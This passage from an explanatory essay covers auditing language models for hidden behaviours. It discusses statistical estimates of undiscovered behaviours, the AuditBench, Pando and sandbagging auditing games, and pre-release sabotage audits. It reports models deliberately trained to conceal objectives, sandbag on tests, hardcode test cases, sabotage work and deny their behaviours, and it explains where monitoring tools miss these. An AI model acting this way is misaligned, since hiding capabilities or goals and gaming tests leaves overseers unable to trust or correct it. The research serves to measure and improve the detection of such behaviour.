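A developer who fixes a problem should therefore run a new search instead of just retesting the vector that revealed it. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* suggests using MELBO this way to check whether a model has really lost its knowledge of a subject, such as biochemistry, or only refuses to discuss it. If the search brings the knowledge back, the removal failed, but the knowledge could still be there even if the search doesn't recover it.

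### Estimating what remains unseen

Researchers can estimate how much they have missed without trying to list everything. Ecologists do this when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. The statistician I. J. Good published one of the main methods in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it grew out of his work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park.

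Suppose researchers draw 512 steering vectors independently from some fixed random procedure, and each vector produces one recognisable behaviour. They see 60 different behaviours, of which 20 appear exactly once and 10 appear exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next vector will produce a new behaviour is the number seen once divided by the number of draws:

f₁/n = 20/512 ≈ 3.9%

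To see why, we can set aside one of the 512 vectors at random. Its behaviour is missing from the other 511 only if it is one of the 20 behaviours that appeared once. The probability of that is 20/512. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the missing mass.

The Chao1 estimator uses the same counts to estimate the total number of behaviours:

60 + f₁²/(2f₂) = 60 + 20²/(2 × 10) = 80

Suppose behaviour i appears λᵢ times on average in a sample of this size, with its count following a Poisson distribution. The expected numbers of behaviours seen zero times, once and twice are then f₀ = Σe^(−λᵢ), f₁ = Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ) and f₂ = Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂, so the expected number of unseen behaviours, f₀, is at least f₁²/(2f₂), with equality only if all the behaviours are equally common. This is why *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these methods to machine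 learning systems, describes Chao's estimator as a lower bound. The true total could be far above 80 if many behaviours are very rare.

By the two estimates, only about 4% of further draws would produce a new behaviour, but the search may have missed at least a quarter of the behaviours. If it missed 20 equally common behaviours, another 512 draws would find about 13 of them.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) argues that software developers should care about how likely users are to encounter an undiscovered bug. Ten bugs behind an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. That makes sense for ordinary bugs, but an auditor worried about a single catastrophe may care more about the rare behaviours.

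### How reliable the estimates are

A sample of 512 is small for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the Good–Turing estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than

1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n)

With n = 512 and 95% confidence, the margin is 23 percentage points, so the upper bound on the missing mass in the example is about 27%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 draws. The formula covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller.

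The estimate is conservative only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs and 50 user reports. The estimate averaged 8.1%, slightly above the true average of 7.7%, but it reached or exceeded the true value in only 57% of individual samples.

A tester who keeps checking the estimate and stops when it looks low enough is more likely to stop when it is misleadingly low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. It works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level, such as 10%. In a simple version, the bettor's money grows by 5% after each test without a new failure and falls by 45% after each test with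 one. If the chance of a new failure is exactly 10%, the bets break even on average, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If the chance is higher, they lose money on average. The probability that the bettor ever multiplies the starting money by 20 while the chance is still 10% or more is therefore at most 1 in 20. The tester can stop once the money has grown 20-fold, which takes 62 tests if no new failures appear. The full method averages over many sizes of bet and many starting times.

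They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had helped identify 538 kinds of failure. Certifying that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. This is a lot of testing for a modest guarantee, since up to one in ten further sessions could still fail in a new way.

### Why a vector search isn't a random sample

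These methods assume that the draws are independent and come from a fixed distribution, but most vector searches violate this. Suppose a model has three dimensions and three behaviours, each controlled by its own axis. A search that requires orthogonal vectors could find each behaviour exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate would then be 3/3, or 100%, although nothing was left to find. Conversely, if a search converged on the same strong behaviour 512 times, nothing would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero, however many weaker behaviours the search had missed.

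The 512 vectors from deep causal transcoding aren't independent draws either, because the method trains them together. Shuffling them wouldn't make them independent. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good–Turing and Chao1 to language-model outputs, averages its results over 150 random orderings of samples that arrived in groups, but warns that this smooths the curves without making the samples independent.

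Software testers face the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like a search for new species and studies the bias that arises when a fuzzer uses earlier results to choose later inputs.

Researchers could avoid the dependence by running MELBO many times from independent random starts, with randomly chosen prompts and no requirement that the vectors be orthogonal. The estimate would then be valid, but it would measure the chance that another run of MELBO finds something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same point about fuzzing, where a bug's frequency depends on the fuzzer's random choices, not on how people use the software. A behaviour that MELBO finds in half its runs might never occur in ordinary use.

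Estimating the risk to users requires tests that resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulated deployment traffic before release. Their method predicted later rates of misbehaviour better than baselines that used deliberately difficult examples from real traffic, and it still gave useful estimates when the conversations came from public datasets.

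Testers can also favour some tasks over others if they know by how much. Li, Hays and colleagues propose a method in which a new failure counts for a tenth as much if its task is ten times as common in testing as in real use. Vector searches don't have known sampling probabilities.

### Estimating how much a model knows

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a smoothed version of the Good–Turing approach to estimate how much language models know. They asked models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems and checked the names against reference sites. They then estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems, 59% of its estimated total of 1,189. When they also counted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items, it named 974, or 40% of an estimated 2,410. The share still unseen therefore depended on what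 counted as a separate item, and a count of behaviours would likewise depend on what counted as a separate behaviour.

The researchers say that models typically express 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge. But in their results for theorems and diseases, which cover nine models, more than half of the shares are above 50%. How they collected answers may also affect the estimates, since a model listing 20 theorems usually avoids repeats.

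### Forecasting rare behaviours

An auditor who already has a particular behaviour in mind needs to know how often it will occur. A model can reply differently each time it receives the same prompt, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p that a prompt produces the behaviour, which may be tiny but not zero. They then look at how p rises among the riskiest prompts as the sample grows, and extrapolate to larger samples.

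Their method converts p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a p of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. A straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to −2.67 at 10,000 prompts and −1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

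In tests on requests for harmful information, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

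The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested, and the researchers assumed that future prompts would resemble past ones. Users who search for weaknesses would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues also discuss searching for a behaviour directly by optimising prompts or retraining the model. They note that this can find cases too rare to matter in practice, and can miss real ones if researchers search in the wrong place or the optimisation gets stuck before finding the best solution.

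Steering can help measure rare behaviours as well as find them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then corrects for the steering. If the steered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce an output, that output counts for a thousandth as much. This technique, called importance sampling, estimates the original model's probability of producing harmful outputs with far fewer samples than sampling it directly. It can underestimate the risk if the steered model rarely produces some of the harmful outputs that the original would.

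In general, no amount of sampling can rule out a planted behaviour if the tests have almost no chance of containing its trigger. Li, Hays and colleagues add that if an unseen failure could do unlimited harm, sampling can't put an upper limit on the expected harm either, however small the missing mass.

### The value of partial coverage

An incomplete list can prove that a model is unsafe, though not that it is safe. One confirmed dangerous behaviour is enough to justify fixing the model or delaying its release, however many others remain unknown. The DeepMind essay, whose author works on sparse autoencoders, makes the similar point that they can be useful even if features don't completely describe a model.

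Olah notes that features often form families, such as neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model has too many features to examine one by one, researchers might study each family as a group. But they could then miss a dangerous feature that differs from the rest of its family.

Combining methods helps most when they have different weaknesses. If two methods each miss 30% of dangerous behaviours, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%. But if they miss the same behaviours, the second adds nothing. Two sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text would both tend to miss a feature that such text never activates, so pairing one of them with a causal search should help more. Olah raises a related concern that an auditor who uses AI systems to do the checking also has to trust those systems. Two different methods could still miss the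 same behaviour if the same language model judged both sets of results and failed to flag it.

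## What audits that look inside models have found

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model can't tell whether the model is safe or the search failed. To measure how much a search misses, researchers use extra training to plant a behaviour in a model, then give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. In many of these tests, even the best method missed between 30% and 70% of what had been planted. Methods that look inside the model often did no better than well-designed prompting.

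### The hidden-objective game

Marks and others at Anthropic ran the best-known test in 2025. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score replies during training, and to conceal that this was its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders were one of several tools used, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the teams' success to inspecting which features were active. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 19% to 99%, which is too wide to be useful.

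People can't repeat an auditing game, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

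The gain from pooling is smaller than it seems. If attempts were independent, just four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step often failed to recognise the right answer. Anthropic reports that agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. It also found that interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning, but an outside auditor may not have the training data. The researchers developed the agents on the same game, so the agents may succeed less often on a new model.

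Finding some of a model's planted behaviours doesn't always reveal the objective behind them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open copy of the model with 52 known behaviours. Its method adds a small set of weights, trained on hundreds of other models with known planted behaviours, that makes a model describe what it has learned. Across 100 general questions, the copy described 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the added weights. Its answers never mentioned the objective of pleasing reward models. An auditor would have had 16 correct findings but no sign of the other 36 behaviours or their common cause.

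### Detection rates by tool

AuditBench tests more behaviours than the game does. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations. They planted each one in four ways, which gave 56 models. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, in a weaker or a stronger form.

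An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks inside the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
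| Starting the model's reply for it, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three, with the agent writing its own prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

With the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of attempts. Steering models towards honesty did worse than using no tool, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

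Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to conceal it. For models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training, the tools made almost no difference. For models given the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

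SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, although they helped with particular behaviours. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, the agent found it in 14 of 16.

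Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming. Despite this evidence, the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code and failed to work out what the model was doing.

The way the researchers chose latents also limited what the SAE could reveal. They recorded activations on 50 general questions, took the 50 most active latents at each token and used a language model to discard tokens whose latents had no common theme. A latent that fires only in a special situation would probably not appear. For example, one planted behaviour occurs only when the context suggests that the model is generating training data. The company Goodfire had trained the SAE on the ordinary Llama model, so it might also lack latents for anything that the planting created.

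Different tools helped agents find different behaviours. Agents with Petri's reports succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts to recognise a model that gives in to mistaken users, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they succeeded in 37 of 64 attempts to recognise a model with strong views on animal welfare, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone.

Shenoy and colleagues' added weights scored 59% on AuditBench, compared with 44% for the best internal tool and 53% for the next-best tool of any kind. But AuditBench itself reports 58.0% for its best tool, so their lead over prompting may be very small. For 50 of the 56 models, at least some replies described the planted behaviour correctly, so the agent probably often failed because it didn't pick out the right description.

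None of AuditBench's 13 tool configurations was an unsupervised search for steering vectors, so it doesn't give a detection rate for methods such as MELBO.

### Why seeing a feature isn't enough

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the weak results from SAEs. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. Each input listed ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining it.

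An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, along with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
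| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients and relevance patching were the only internal methods that consistently helped, and in most cases they added only three to five points. Gradients measure how much a small change in each fact would change the decision, much as a Jacobian does for activations. Relevance patching refines this idea.

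Zhong and colleagues then checked what each method had measured. Gradients and relevance patching separated the facts in the rule from the irrelevant ones fairly well, scoring above 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. SAE latents scored at chance. The SAEs did respond to the facts, but a model represents the colour of a car whether or not colour affects its decision. As the first section described, representing information is different from using it, which limits what an auditor can learn from a list of active features.

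Perhaps nobody had yet found the best way to use the SAEs. To test this, the researchers had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor. It tried 78 variants, including some that used SAE latents, but improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and others tested whether auditors could detect planted sandbagging, behaviour that makes a model look weaker than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, of which two deliberately did badly on certain tests and three were harmless. A second team had to tell them apart.

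In the first phase, the second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model. They also gave false alarms, because the first team had given the models distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. SAEs seemed promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, so this isn't good evidence that SAEs would have changed the result.

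In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Such false alarms matter less to a developer who only wants to remove sandbagging than to an auditor who has to report which models are sandbagging.

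The unsupervised steering searches described earlier have been tested in this way twice. Starting from one prompt without any trigger, MELBO missed one of the three behaviours planted in a 1.8-billion-parameter model. In the chat version, only 3 of the 100 vectors reproduced a planted behaviour. If those three were placed randomly in the list, an auditor who checked only the first 20 vectors would have had about an even chance of seeing none of them.

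In the other test, deep causal transcoding raised the password-locked mathematics model's score from 3% to 23%, but the model's full ability was 65%. The method therefore missed 42 of the 62 hidden percentage points, or 68%. An auditor without the password would have known that the model could score above 3%, but not that its full ability was far above 23%.

These results can't be compared directly with those of the sandbagging game, because the models and tasks differ. They suggest that one correct example can help more than a large search without labels. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities without being deliberately trained to.

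### How planting a behaviour affects the result

All these detection rates depend on how the researchers trained the models. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant the same three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Internal tools still found the habit much more easily in some models than in others, and the ranking of training methods changed with the habit, the tool and the underlying model. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

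The habit was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's original training than when they added it afterwards. It was even harder to find in most models that had learned it by imitating another model. Natural behaviours come from ordinary training, so tests that add a behaviour afterwards may overstate how well tools that look inside models would work in practice.

Tests on models with planted behaviours may also underestimate the tools used to look inside them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. In 80 of the Pando models, scores on a test of chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. They then retrained the models with a gentler method. Where this restored more of a model's general ability, it also tended to improve results from the logit lens, a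 tool that reads activations as predictions of the next word.

Among 19 models that Szablewski and colleagues built, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Damage from planting could therefore explain some of the poor results for internal tools, but it can't easily explain all of them, since prompting was tested on the same damaged models.

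### What developers do before release

Developers also audit models without a planted behaviour, where nobody knows the right answer. Anthropic tested its own auditing procedure on five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two harmless ones for comparison (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly.

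This test examined behaviour rather than internal features. Although the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, the automated tester's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. The tester had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these were lost among thousands of others when it combined the results. The human auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Averaging over internal features could cause the same problem, because one dangerous feature among a million would barely change the average.

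Anthropic's more recent audits also look inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Anthropic's published report on the model's testing. For each transcript from the behavioural audit, an investigator uses interpretability tools to look for particular internal states, such as a belief that the situation is a test. A judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the state is connected to something the model chose to do.

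By this measure, a belief that it was being tested influenced Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that the card gives little indication of how the belief changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. This is one reason to look inside them.

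The method takes transcripts that the behavioural audit has already produced and scores them for predefined states, rather than searching for unknown directions. It can reveal a hidden reason for something the model did, but if none of the transcripts triggers a behaviour, there may be no internal sign of it to find. The method therefore can't support a claim to have checked every feature.

In its work on auditing agents, Anthropic said that knowing whether an audit has caught everything is a major unsolved challenge. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

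### Can looking inside provide assurance?

The argument for internal methods is strongest when a model's explanations can't be trusted. In Pando, asking the model for an explanation worked better than any internal tool when the explanations were true, but worse than having no extra information when they were false. Relevance patching worked about equally well in both cases. An auditor usually can't tell in advance whether the explanations are true, so a method that doesn't depend on them is valuable even if it adds only a few points.

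Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any such method can add. If I is the information that a tool provides about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already has, measured in nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), the best possible accuracy can rise by at most

√(I/2)

For example, with I = 0.02, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. A tool may reveal a lot about a model's internal state and still have an I close to zero, either because the information doesn't affect the decision or because prompting had already revealed it.

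Zhong and colleagues are pessimistic because their models were small and their rules simple, so methods that fail there are unlikely to succeed on harder problems. Sheshadri and colleagues see more room for improvement. They found that agents often had the right evidence but failed to use it, and they expect more capable agents to need less help from carefully designed tools. If they are right, a low detection rate partly reflects the auditor's ability. Their view gets some support from the hidden-objective game, where interpretability tools helped, and from the SAE's success with the model that opposed AI regulation.

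However, a tool that helps to find problems may still give little assurance when it finds none. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of the kind in AuditBench. The auditor uses a method that finds 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The chance that the model has a hidden behaviour is now

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

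For the hardest AuditBench models, where tools succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on average, the chance would fall only to 8%. The assumption about false alarms is also generous, and AuditBench can't test it because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses.

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, an audit that finds none can lower that chance to 0.1% only if its method detects more than 99% of hidden behaviours. To show with 95% confidence that a method is that good, researchers would have to test it on about 330 independent planted behaviours and find every one. AuditBench has 14. The result would apply to a real model only if its hidden behaviours were about as easy to find as the planted ones.
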